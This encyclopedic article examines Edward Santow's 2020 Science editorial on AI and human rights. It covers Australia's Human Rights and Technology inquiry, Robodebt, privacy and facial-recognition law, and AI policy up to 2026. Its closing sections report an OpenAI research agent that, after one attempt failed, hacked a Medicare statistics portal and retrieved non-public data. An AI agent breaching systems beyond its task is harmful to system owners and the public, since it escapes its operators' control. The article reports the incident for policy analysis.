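# Edward Santow's 2020 Science editorial "Emerging from AI utopia"

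## The Australian Human Rights Commission's technology project before April 2020

"Emerging from AI utopia" is a one-page editorial on the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) and the laws that could protect people from them. Edward Santow, then Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, wrote it for the 3 April 2020 issue of the journal *Science*. By then he had spent almost two years leading a public inquiry into the same subject, the Human Rights and Technology project of the Australian Human Rights Commission (the Commission). The inquiry had already produced a long draft of the changes he wanted in Australian law and policy, and his view of what the law needed had changed during that work.

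### The Commission and Australian rights law

The Commission is an independent public body that promotes and protects human rights in Australia under the Australian Human Rights Commission Act 1986. When someone complains of a breach of federal discrimination or human rights law, the Commission can try to help the two sides settle. It also educates the public, develops policy and holds inquiries. It cannot change the law. Its inquiries end in recommendations, and the government decides what to do with them.

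Santow took office in August 2016 as one of seven commissioners, each with a separate field, according to Kirkby in *Ethical AI will be a competitive advantage*. Rosalind Croucher headed the Commission as its President. Santow's field covered technology, refugees and migration, the rights of LGBTI Australians, and counterterrorism and national security, according to the host of the Australia Institute's 2021 webinar *Artificial Intelligence*.

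Australia has no federal bill or charter of rights, so anyone who wants to complain about an algorithm first has to find a specific law that applies. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper* (2018), Santow and his staff described the existing protections. The Constitution protects a few rights, chiefly a freedom of political communication that the High Court has read into it. Federal statutes ban discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability, and the Privacy Act 1988 partly protects the right to privacy. Judge-made law adds some protections, including the right to a fair hearing. The states and territories have their own discrimination and privacy laws, but in 2018 the Commission counted only two with a statutory bill of rights, Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory. Ministers usually have to explain how a new bill affects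 human rights, and a parliamentary committee checks the bill against international law.

Australia has also signed seven core human rights treaties. *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021), the project's closing document, lists them all. Some UN bodies will hear a complaint that Australia has broken one of these treaties, but their findings are generally unenforceable.

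This protection is uneven. A lender whose software rejects people because of their race breaks federal law. There was no equivalent federal right to sue for a serious invasion of privacy, and the Commission later asked for one. It has since also drawn up a model for a federal Human Rights Act. According to InnovationAus' *National rights law needed to reduce AI risk*, the Commission wants the Act to state that the same standards of procedural fairness apply to every decision by a public authority, however the authority reaches it.

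### From the issues paper to the Discussion Paper

Santow launched the project at a conference in Sydney on 24 July 2018 and released the issues paper the same day. About 450 people attended the conference, according to *Technology and Human Rights* (2018), a news item from the Commonwealth Forum of National Human Rights Institutions (CFNHRI). The issues paper was mostly background and analysis, with a few consultation questions at the ends of sections. One was what gaps, if any, Australian law had in this area.

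Much of the issues paper concerns decisions about individuals. Its main example is COMPAS, software that some judges in the United States consulted on bail and sentencing. COMPAS scored each defendant's likelihood of reoffending from 1 to 10, using more than 100 factors that did not include race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed about 5,000 defendants in one Florida county and found that, among those who did not go on to reoffend, African Americans were more than twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, maintained that the tool was fair and refused to disclose how it worked. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the tool's use after a defendant's challenge, because the sentencing judge had also relied on independent factors.

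This problem is usually called algorithmic bias, where a decision-making tool produces outputs that result in unfairness, which sometimes amounts to unlawful discrimination. Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent it, as Santow explained in the Governance Institute's *Human Rights Commissioner, Edward Santow — AI and human rights*, an interview from early 2019. Where people of one ethnic background are concentrated in certain districts, an address is a good indicator of ethnicity. A system that learns from crime records can then rate the people of a district, and so in effect an ethnic group, less favourably without having a field for race.

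Secrecy makes such discrimination hard to deal with in law. A person who suspects discrimination may be unable to prove it if nobody outside the company can see how the tool reached its result, and discrimination against many people may go unnoticed. The Commission therefore wanted checks before a system goes into use as well as remedies afterwards. It gave the example of a judge who sentences young people more harshly than adults. The courts could correct each sentence on appeal, or remove the judge, but it would be better never to have appointed that judge.

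The Australian Human Rights Commission planned to publish draft proposals in early 2019 and final recommendations by early 2020, but it missed both dates. In January 2019 it instead published *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) with the World Economic Forum, a white paper on whether Australia needed a new organisation to lead on responsible innovation in AI. The draft proposals, known as the Discussion Paper, followed on 16 December 2019. The paper had 232 pages and 29 proposals, according to Global Government Forum's *Australia sets out proposals to protect public from dangers of emerging tech* (2019). The Commission described the text as "written in pencil rather than ink" and took comments until 10 March 2020.

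A scandal over welfare debts made the Discussion Paper timely. Centrelink, the agency that pays social security, had used an automated system, nicknamed robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid. The system treated a person's earnings as constant throughout the year. Earnings often varied, and people then had to prove that they did not owe the money. In November 2019, a month before the paper came out, the federal government conceded in court that it had unlawfully demanded repayment of debts that did not exist.

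### What the Commission proposed

The Australian Human Rights Commission's proposals on AI rest on three principles, which its *Discussion Paper* (2019) page gives as goals: the use of AI should comply with human rights law, minimise harm and be accountable. In the Commission's media release *Commission calls for ethical AI* (2019), accountability means that anyone affected by a significant decision should be able to understand its basis and challenge it.

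Most of the AI proposals apply only to "AI-informed decision making". In 2018 the Commission had used that phrase loosely, for anything from a human considering a computer's score to a process with almost no human involvement. The Discussion Paper required first that the decision have a legal or similarly significant effect on an individual, wording also found in the European Union's data protection law, and second that AI have materially assisted in making it. Academics at the Allens Hub, a research centre at the University of New South Wales, objected to the second test. They argued that people need protection because of how organisations make decisions in practice, and that a rule about "intelligence" might not cover all automated or data-driven decisions. For example, a lawyer could argue that Robodebt, whose central flaw was a crude assumption about income, involved no AI.

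The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Technology Project Discussion Paper Submission Form* (2020) contains the wording of all 29 proposals. The one that drew headlines was a moratorium on facial recognition. SBS, the Australian broadcaster, quoted the Commission's reason, which was emerging evidence that the technology is generally less accurate for women and for people from ethnic and racial minorities. The ban was narrower than the headlines suggested, because it covered only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Unlocking a phone with one's face would have stayed legal, and the ban would have ended once Parliament had passed a proper legal framework. The timing was politically good because a parliamentary committee had recently rejected the government's own facial recognition legislation over privacy concerns, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted.

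Two further proposals concerned people's right to information. The first was that the government should legislate so that individuals are told when AI has played a material part in a significant decision about their rights. The second was that they should be able to demand both an explanation that a lay person can follow and one that an expert can test, but only if they would have had a right to an explanation had no AI been involved. *Human Rights in a robot world* (Mellis, Fairweather and colleagues, 2020) leaves this condition out of its summary. The second proposal would have stopped organisations from using AI to escape an existing duty to give reasons, but it would not have imposed that duty on the many private companies that have none. A separate, stronger proposal was that if a system cannot produce reasonable explanations, nobody should deploy it where its decisions could infringe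 human rights.

The Commission also asked for a statutory cause of action for serious invasion of privacy, which would let people sue under an act of Parliament. It proposed that whoever deploys an AI-informed system be presumed legally liable for its use unless they could show otherwise. Before introducing such a system, government agencies would have to weigh its costs and benefits and consult the people most likely to be affected. They could go ahead only if legislation expressly allowed it and adequate human rights protections were in place.

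In Proposal 19, the Commission answered the question in the January white paper by proposing an AI Safety Commissioner. This independent statutory office, funded wholly or mainly by the government, would monitor the use of AI, supply policy expertise and build up the knowledge of existing regulators. The proposal lists no power to investigate or fine companies. Enforcement would stay with existing bodies, such as the privacy regulator.

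The last ten proposals concern access to technology for people with disability. They include a new standard for digital communication technology under the Disability Discrimination Act and at least 14 hours a week of audio description on each television channel.

### Weak enforcement and missing law

When the Discussion Paper came out, Santow told Sadler in *Edward Santow on AI and human rights* that the Commission had expected a strong case for "a huge amount of new legislation". Instead, it found that Australia already had strong laws to protect human rights, and that the main problem was a failure to enforce them vigorously when it came to AI.

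An *enforcement gap* exists where a law already covers a harm but nobody applies it effectively to AI. A *legislative gap* exists where no law covers the harm, so a new one is needed. Santow changed his mind about how much of the trouble to attribute to each.

The change had begun by the Governance Institute interview, a few months after the launch, when Santow was already suggesting that the answer might be to start with existing rules, though there would "probably" be some gaps. In May 2019 he told Cornish (2019), in *Q&A*, about "regulatory lag", meaning that laws exist but people have been slow to apply them consistently to new technology. After the consultations on the Discussion Paper, he told Kirkby that they had found some gaps in legislation, but that applying existing law was still the much bigger task.

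In these interviews Santow states this conclusion without naming an Australian regulator that had the power to act on AI and failed to use it. Robodebt is probably the strongest evidence for it. The debt demands were unlawful under existing law, and it still took litigation to make the government admit it. But Santow drew a different lesson from Robodebt in the Discussion Paper, where he argued that it was time to set new rules, according to Global Government Forum.

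The proposals are also hard to divide between the two kinds of gap. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin counted five new legislative measures among those on AI, a fair number for an inquiry that had found the existing law strong. The right to sue over privacy fills a legislative gap, but the proposals on notice and explanation are harder to classify. Discrimination law already forbids a lender to reject applicants for their race, but a rejected applicant who does not know that software made the decision, or cannot find out how, has little chance of using that law. These proposals would therefore use new legislation to address weak enforcement. Santow's position is easier to defend if we read him as wanting few new prohibitions and several new laws to make the existing prohibitions work.

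### Law before ethics

Santow was impatient with AI ethics for the same reason. By late 2019 companies and governments had produced many ethical frameworks for AI, and Australia's federal government had just added one for the private sector. The Discussion Paper criticized this "proliferation of overlapping ethical frameworks" and proposed that an independent body examine whether they worked. Santow told Sadler that such frameworks belong on a third tier, below laws and regulators. With new technology, he said, people had reversed this order. They began with an ethical framework and might never ask whether the law applied.

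Santow gave race as an example. An ethical question leaves a person a choice, he said, whereas "racial discrimination is not a choice at all, everyone must comply". He thought it dangerous to call racial discrimination an ethical issue because that suggests a company may weigh it against other things and decide for itself. He also told the Governance Institute that an engineer instructed to build a very specific product and to "do no harm" has been given almost no practical guidance on the second part. Human rights law, by contrast, has developed over 70 years, and companies could at least begin by complying with its basic principles.

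Santow thought ethical frameworks very useful where the law is "appropriately silent", but it is hard to tell appropriate silence from a legislative gap. Race is the easiest case for his argument, because Australia has had a federal statute against racial discrimination since 1975. Privacy fits his argument less well. International human rights law, developed over 70 years, also does not bind an Australian company the way a statute does. The treaties apply directly to states, and because Australia has no federal bill of rights, much of the protection in them has legal force there only where Parliament or the courts have supplied it.

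## What the editorial argued and who cited it

Santow's *Emerging from AI utopia* (2020) appeared on page 9 of *Science*, volume 368, issue 6486, less than four weeks after the Commission stopped taking comments on the Discussion Paper. This account of its argument relies on the published summary and one notice from the time, not on the full text. In the three-sentence summary, Santow describes the problem and asks which existing legal frameworks can protect people from it. This account takes his answer from Justicia's *Emerging from AI utopia* (2020), a notice of two short paragraphs that the Canadian website had online by 2 April, the day before the issue date.

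Together the two texts give an argument in five steps:

1. People often present AI as something that will improve every part of life, including health, jobs and how we connect.
2. People also use AI to surveil, to discriminate and to cause other harms.
3. Existing laws cover AI just as they cover anything else.
4. Those laws need more rigorous and effective application where new technology is involved.
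5. Targeted reform should fill the gaps that the spread of AI has exposed.

Few readers in 2020 would have disputed that AI can do harm. The editorial's legal claims are more open to argument, and they are separate from one another. Even if existing law covers AI, the claim that regulators, courts and agencies apply it badly needs its own evidence. The call for targeted reform adds the judgement that the gaps in the law are small enough to fill one at a time. A critic could accept that the law covers AI and still think the gaps are very large.

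According to Justicia, Santow "insists" on better application and "also suggests" reform. He gave interviewers the same order of priority after the Discussion Paper, but such a short paraphrase is weak evidence of how he weighted the two in the editorial. Neither text mentions a statute, regulator or particular gap. The same general approach persists in Australia's 2025 National AI Plan, which, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), keeps existing law as the foundation and promises targeted action where gaps appear.

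### Robodebt as a test

The Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a useful test of the legal steps because a court and a royal commission have since examined it closely. The example is this reference's own, though Santow connected the scheme with new technology elsewhere. On the day the government conceded in court, he warned on Twitter against a "make fast and break things" attitude of trying out new systems on vulnerable people, as Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019) reported.

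The scheme began as a 2015 budget measure to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Officials were considering more than 850,000 possible cases and expected to collect over A$1 billion, according to the Law Society Journal. The system assumed constant earnings because it used "income averaging". It spread the pay in a person's tax records evenly over the fortnights of the period, then compared the result with what the person had told Centrelink for each fortnight.

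Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Their annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. The system would therefore count $1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight on benefits, and could raise a debt even though the person had reported everything correctly.

This broke the Social Security Act 1991. Under the Act, a benefit payment becomes a debt to the government "if, and only if" a provision expressly makes it one, as Victoria Legal Aid argued in court for a client. The relevant provision applied only if the person had not been entitled to the benefit. For many payments, entitlement depended on income in the particular fortnight, which an annual average cannot establish. In the class action over the scheme, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Federal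 Court judge Murphy (2021) declared such debt decisions invalid where averaged tax data was the government's only evidence for its assumption about a person's income.

That declaration does not depend on the use of a computer, and a clerk with a calculator would have broken the same law. According to the royal commission's report, as quoted in the Law Society Journal, officials had averaged incomes by hand before Robodebt, but "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement and with other information to check the answer against. Automation turned an occasional shortcut into the basis for hundreds of thousands of debts. Robodebt therefore clearly supports Santow's claim that existing law covers new technology.

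The remedy was slow. Deanna Amato learned of her debt in January 2019, when the government took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. Centrelink said it had overpaid her $2,754 in study allowance in 2012 and had sent its letters to an old address, according to Pro Bono Australia. Her lawyers brought her case as a test case. On 19 November Centrelink emailed staff telling them to stop asserting debts based on averages alone. Eight days later the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to, and the government conceded that the averaging process behind her debt was unlawful, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice* (2019). She got her money back with $92 in interest.

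By then the scheme had run for more than four years, and everyone else affected waited longer. In 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero all debts based on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised that June, according to *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024), an overview from APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Murphy approved a settlement that ended the class action in June 2021, almost six years after the scheme began. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The government that took office in 2022 says there were more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

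The settlement also shows a limit to how far existing law could help these people. They had sued in negligence for stress, anxiety and stigma as well as for their money. The government agreed to pay $112 million, including legal costs, but this was interest for certain group members, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The court regarded the negligence claims as "something of a distraction", according to Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. Because the case settled, the court did not decide whether the law would have compensated anyone for distress.

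### Which kind of gap Robodebt was

On the definitions, Robodebt was an enforcement gap, because a law covered the harm from the first day and people had applied it successfully. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the scheme stayed in place despite several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous rulings against income averaging by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. A win at the tribunal helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept averaging other people's incomes.

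The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of them aimed at this. One was that the agency set up a system to identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials. Another was that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance social security decisions with important conclusions of law, so that later claimants can find rulings against the government. The commission's report also contains what the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) called "damning comments" on two oversight bodies, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner.

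But applying the law more strictly means something different when the government itself is breaking it. Robodebt needed officials to find out whether their own plan was legal and act on the answer, rather than a regulator to catch a company. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that each new budget proposal include a statement of whether it requires a change in the law, with any legal advice on the point attached. It was hard to prove how much the people in charge knew. Murphy thought it should have been obvious to them that many people on benefits do not earn a steady income, but he saw little evidence in the class action that ministers and senior officials actually knew the system was unlawful.

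Robodebt could also be called a legislative gap, or at least a problem that requires legislation to fix. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said that where an agency automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review and a plain-language explanation of the process, and independent experts should have access to the business rules and algorithms. The royal commission also suggested a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Even its plan for better enforcement involves new law, since it wanted departments to have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations and the Ombudsman to have a new power to obtain information.

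The case supports the editorial's order of applying existing law first and reforming it second, but it doesn't support stopping after the first step. It was also an unusually easy case, because the flaw was arithmetic that a tribunal member could check. The law still took four years to stop it, and would probably struggle more with a system whose workings a company keeps secret. The example can't show how large the remaining gaps in the law are, because the Social Security Act had a precise rule on when a debt exists, and many other harms aren't covered by such a rule.

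### The objection from weak rights protection

Australia's lack of a bill of rights matters here because applying existing law more rigorously will not achieve much if that law offers little protection. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) describes Australia as the only Western democracy without comprehensive, enforceable protection of human rights. An essay from Future Leaders argues that Australia has relied on its democratic system and a highly politicised Parliament to protect rights, which is insufficient when AI can institutionalise violations below the surface.

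The most detailed version comes from the Castan Centre for Human Rights Law at Monash University, which responded to the Discussion Paper in 2020. In *Submission to the Human Rights Commission Discussion Paper*, O'Sullivan, Ng and colleagues supported most of the proposals they discussed but found a weakness in the definition of AI-informed decision making. Its test of a "legal, or similarly significant, effect" came from the European Union, where people have binding fundamental rights and a decision that affects one of them can count as having a legal effect. People in most of Australia have fewer such rights, so the same test protects them less. The Castan Centre recommended a federal charter of rights and wanted to drop the word "similarly" in case courts read it as a high threshold.

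Privacy is the Castan Centre's best example. The High Court held in 2001 that nothing prevented the recognition of a common law right to privacy, but by 2020 no Australian appeal court had recognised one, although courts in the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Canada had. O'Sullivan and colleagues argued that a bill of rights or similar legislation had given judges in each of those countries a framework to build on, even where, as in New Zealand, it contained no general right to privacy. Australian judges had no federal equivalent. They could extend the older action for breach of confidence to cover some leaks of personal information, but it did not cover watching or following someone without disclosing anything.

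This is a problem for the editorial because surveillance is one of the two harms Santow names in his summary. It is also a problem for the idea that the spread of AI exposed the gaps. Law reform bodies had been recommending a right to sue for invasion of privacy since at least 2008, but successive federal governments had declined to legislate, and AI made that omission more serious.

Even where the law does apply, more vigorous enforcement would not help much if an agency cannot say why its AI system reached a result. Two federal statutes already require many government decision makers to give written reasons on request, with their findings of fact and the evidence behind them. A machine-learning system produces its results by recognising patterns in data, and its steps may not translate into such reasons. O'Sullivan and colleagues thought it was unclear how this duty would work for AI-informed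 decisions and asked for amendments or a new statute.

The Allens Hub academics wanted the Commission to treat human rights as part of a broader law reform project, according to Allens Hub's *Submission*. They also wanted more weight put on freedom of information law, by relaxing the exemptions that let government agencies withhold material. This would be targeted reform in the editorial's sense, since it repairs an existing statute. They wanted a human to reconsider any AI-informed decision that someone challenges. They opposed presuming a decision unlawful when nobody can give proper reasons for it, and preferred funding research into better decision making. But both they and the Castan Centre backed a moratorium on facial recognition rather than relying on existing law in the meantime, and the Allens Hub academics wanted it for police use in particular.

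All this weakens Santow's description of the necessary reform as "targeted", but not his claim about coverage, because a weak law can cover AI as fully as a strong one. A right to sue over serious invasions of privacy is a targeted reform, but a federal charter of rights is not. If Australia needs a charter before its other laws can protect people from AI, the editorial understates how much reform is needed.

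Robodebt is also a reason for some caution about the charter. The government ignored a plain statutory rule and a series of tribunal rulings for more than four years. A charter would have given lawyers another ground of challenge, but people with debts would still have needed to find a lawyer and go to court, and Murphy described many of them as ill-equipped to understand or dispute the claims against them. The objection is strong for surveillance but much weaker for welfare debts or racial discrimination, where Parliament had already legislated.

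### Citations

Very little writing about the editorial has turned up. Justicia relayed its legal argument and the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy reprinted Santow's summary in a digest, both without comment. Searches of arXiv, PubMed Central and the open web by title, author and DOI found no scholarly work that cites it for any claim. The searches did not include a citation index, so such work may well exist.

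Scholars cite the project's Final Report, a far longer text available from May 2021. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) cites its recommendation that government agencies assess the human rights impact of an AI-informed system before using it for administrative decisions. In education research, *Personalization in Australian K-12 classrooms* uses the report as a framework for thinking about teaching software. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) places it among works that often leave out how rights protection could scale in the long term and how engineers could turn a duty to respect rights into technical solutions. All three discuss the Final Report's ideas, though any of them might also cite the editorial.

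## What Australian governments did from 2021 to 2026

The Commission published the Final Report, with its 38 recommendations, in May 2021. By March 2023 the government still had not responded, according to Biometric Update's news report *Australian commission calls for human rights law to curb AI bias*. A new government had taken office in the meantime. There is no sign of a formal response since then. In its fact sheet *Technology* (April 2026), the Commission was still asking the government to implement the report and mentioned no response.

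Federal governments acted on several subjects that the Commission had raised during the project. They reformed parts of privacy law. They also proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI, but then dropped them in favour of existing law. In late 2026, after an AI agent broke into a government website, they promised a regulator and a new law.

### The Commission after Santow

The Commission kept pressing for legal change after Santow left office in 2021, and some of its proposals went well beyond targeted reform. Its March 2023 model for a federal Human Rights Act would require courts to interpret legislation in line with the Act where possible, and would let the Commission conciliate human rights complaints. Croucher, its President, most wanted officials to consider rights while making laws, policies and decisions, before anyone had to complain, according to Biometric Update. Parliament has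 not passed such an Act, and the model would do little about private companies because it concerns decisions by public bodies.

Four months later, the Australian Human Rights Commission responded to a government consultation on AI with *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its argument on privacy gives reason to doubt that better enforcement would achieve much. Privacy regulation has traditionally relied on informed choice, in which a company explains what it will do with people's data and they decide whether to accept. The Commission thought this insufficient even where people understand the risks. They keep using services they distrust, often because they have no reasonable alternative, and companies offer their terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. AI makes the choice harder because a company can combine small, apparently harmless pieces of data into an intimate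 profile. The Commission cited a 2020 survey in which 76% of people thought it unfair to use personal information to make predictions about them.

If that is right, a regulator could enforce every consent rule and much of the harm would remain. The Commission asked the government to consider models that do not put the main burden on individuals. One would require businesses to act in their customers' best interests, similar to the duties financial advisers owe. Another would let regulators restrict harmful uses of data, much as they can already act against unsafe products.

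The Commission and the Actuaries Institute also published guidance for insurers on how existing anti-discrimination law applies to the use of AI in pricing and underwriting.

### Privacy law

The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 comes closest to the targeted reform Santow had asked for. It created a statutory tort, in force since 10 June 2025, that lets people sue for serious invasions of privacy. The tort covers intrusion, such as watching or recording someone, as well as misuse of their information, so it fills the gap the Castan Centre had described in 2020.

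It has limits that matter for AI. The person suing must show that the invasion was intentional or reckless, so a company that exposes people's data only through carelessness is not liable under it. The Act also exempts enforcement bodies, such as the police, when they reasonably believe the invasion is necessary for their enforcement work. Much police surveillance would probably fall under that exemption.

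A second change takes effect on 10 December 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*). From then on, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make decisions that could significantly affect a person's rights or interests, or to do something substantially and directly related to making them. The policies must also describe the kinds of decisions and personal information involved.

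The new duty applies to computer programs of any kind, which avoids a weakness in the Commission's own proposal. The Allens Hub academics had objected that a rule about AI might miss a crude automated system. In other respects the duty is much weaker than what the Commission wanted. Rejected applicants cannot learn from a general statement in a privacy policy that software rejected their own application, and the duty gives nobody a right to an explanation.

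The government evidently regards the work as unfinished. Carolino (2026), in *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*, reports that the government's AI safety priorities in July 2026 included privacy and a framework for automated decision making. The royal commission on Robodebt had asked the government to consider such a framework three years earlier.

### Facial recognition

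In its Final Report, the Commission called for a temporary ban on facial recognition in "high-risk" government decisions until new laws were in place, according to iTnews' *Human Rights Commission calls for temporary ban on 'high-risk' govt facial recognition*. Parliament later passed the Identity Verification Services Act 2023, which gave a legal basis to the government's own services for matching a face to an identity document. For other uses, Australia has depended mostly on the Privacy Act 1988, and the privacy regulator's cases under it are the best evidence of how far existing law can regulate them.

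In 2021 the regulator found that Clearview AI, an American company, had broken the Act by collecting images of Australians' faces from the web for a searchable database. It ordered the company to stop and to delete the images. A tribunal largely upheld the finding in 2023, but in August 2024 the regulator announced that it would take no further action against Clearview. The law covered Clearview's conduct, but enforcing the order against a foreign company was harder.

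The Privacy Act applies to facial recognition but may permit a good deal of it, as the case of the hardware chain Bunnings suggests. Between 2018 and 2021, Bunnings scanned the faces of customers entering dozens of its stores to look for people it had banned. In November 2024 the regulator published a decision that this was unlawful, partly because the customers had not consented. The Administrative Review Tribunal partly reversed the decision in February 2026. It held that Bunnings could rely on an exception to the consent rule because it was responding to serious crime and violence in its stores, but that the company had failed to inform customers properly.

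By then, Santow was a professor of responsible technology at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), where he led a project on a model law for facial recognition. In UTS's recorded webinar *Uses & misuses of facial recognition technology*, he said its aim was to set "red lines" where the law would prohibit the technology or impose very strict safeguards, and to encourage safe innovation elsewhere. He published the proposal with Nicholas Davis and Lauren Perry in September 2022.

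In the webinar he distinguished misuse of the technology from overuse. Misuse includes relying on it despite its uneven accuracy, for example when police identify a suspect, and better technology might fix that. Overuse would remain a concern even if the software never made an error, because a society could still slide into mass surveillance. Overuse is a much stronger reason for new law, since a discrimination claim is little help against a system that is equally accurate for everyone.

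One of his guests, the human rights lawyer Aaina Agarwal, doubted that any such law could draw the line safely. Even if police could use facial recognition only with a warrant and only for crimes such as terrorism or child abduction, the cameras and databases would still have to exist, and she thought the risk of having them too great. Duncan Anderson of the New South Wales police saw more benefit in checking that someone is who they claim to be, which can protect people from identity theft. He also distinguished matching two photographs from software that infers a person's traits from their face. The disagreement is about whether limits on use can hold once the means of surveillance exist, and Santow's model law works only if they can.

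The moratorium Santow proposed in 2019 was to last until Parliament had passed a legal framework for facial recognition, so he already thought the technology needed one. The model law set out the framework that his proposal had lacked, and the project does not mean he had given up on existing law. In the webinar, he did not revisit the broader question of whether poor enforcement is a bigger problem than missing law.

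### The mandatory rules that the government dropped

In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. Organisations would have had to test their systems, keep them under human oversight, tell people about decisions made with AI and let them challenge the results. The last two requirements would have given legal force to ideas close to the Commission's own, and would have applied to private companies as well as government agencies. One option in the consultation was a dedicated AI Act.

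The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped this approach and relied on existing legal frameworks, as the Australian Human Rights Commission noted with evident disappointment. The government reasoned that Australia already had a strong body of largely technology-neutral law to build on. In August 2025 its economic adviser, the Productivity Commission, had urged the government to pause the guardrails until it had finished reviewing where existing law fell short. The Australian Government (2026) kept this position in its March 2026 response to a Senate inquiry into AI.

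The plan shows how easily a government can use the editorial's reasoning to postpone reform. In April 2026, nearly three years after the royal commission's report, specific safeguards on AI were still mostly voluntary and AI in government decisions lacked appropriate legislative safeguards, according to the Commission.

The plan did bring one new institution, the Australian AI Safety Institute, whose job is to monitor and test AI and share information about its risks. The Commission thought the institute might "to some extent" fulfil the Commission's earlier request for an AI Safety Commissioner, although it had wanted an independent statutory office and the institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

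Keeping existing law was sometimes the stricter option. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted copyright law changed so they could train models on Australian works without first negotiating licences, but the government refused, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

Australia's caution about binding rules was also fairly typical. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predated general-purpose AI. None of the jurisdictions outside the European Union legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

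### The Medicare portal breach

On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, moved back towards legislation. He announced an Office of AI in his department to coordinate national standards in areas such as energy, copyright, education and labour rights, as reported in SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026). The government was still designing a "digital duty of care", which would require online services to reduce foreseeable harms. By late August it intended to legislate the AI standards in early 2027, but the details it had agreed with state leaders mainly concerned data centres' use of energy, water and land, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026).

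Neither side of that meeting knew that an AI agent had already broken into a federal website. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics institute. It then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes this sequence, drawing on emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

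OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare and Centrelink, first saw the email about 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent. The portal was one of at least four Australian government websites that OpenAI's agents had breached, according to The Straits Times.

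The incident casts some doubt on the claim that existing laws cover AI as they cover anything else. "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking," said Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales. But it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason.

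The obstacle is probably intent, because hacking offences generally depend on what a person meant to do or knew, and there is no indication that anyone at OpenAI told the agent to break in. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, seems to have been thinking of this when he objected to the defence that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". This looks like a legislative gap as the Commission's project defined it, and a clearer one than Robodebt.

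The slow notification was also partly a legal problem. Australian law had recently begun to require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, and policy experts expected the government to create a similar duty for AI companies whose products cause intrusions. Such a duty on OpenAI would not have shortened the time the agency took to read its inbox.

### The planned regulator

On 10 November 2026 the government announced in response that it would create an AI safety regulator and write mandatory safety and security rules into the standards due in early 2027. The rules would apply to every developer of frontier AI (the most advanced models) that wants to operate in Australia. According to White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, developers would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use, assess serious risks,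 submit to outside evaluation and disclose their safety frameworks. They would also have to report incidents rapidly, including cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations and the regulator would impose the penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. One was to consider options for criminal law reform, including a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors could then argue about the company's precautions rather than whether anyone intended the hacking.

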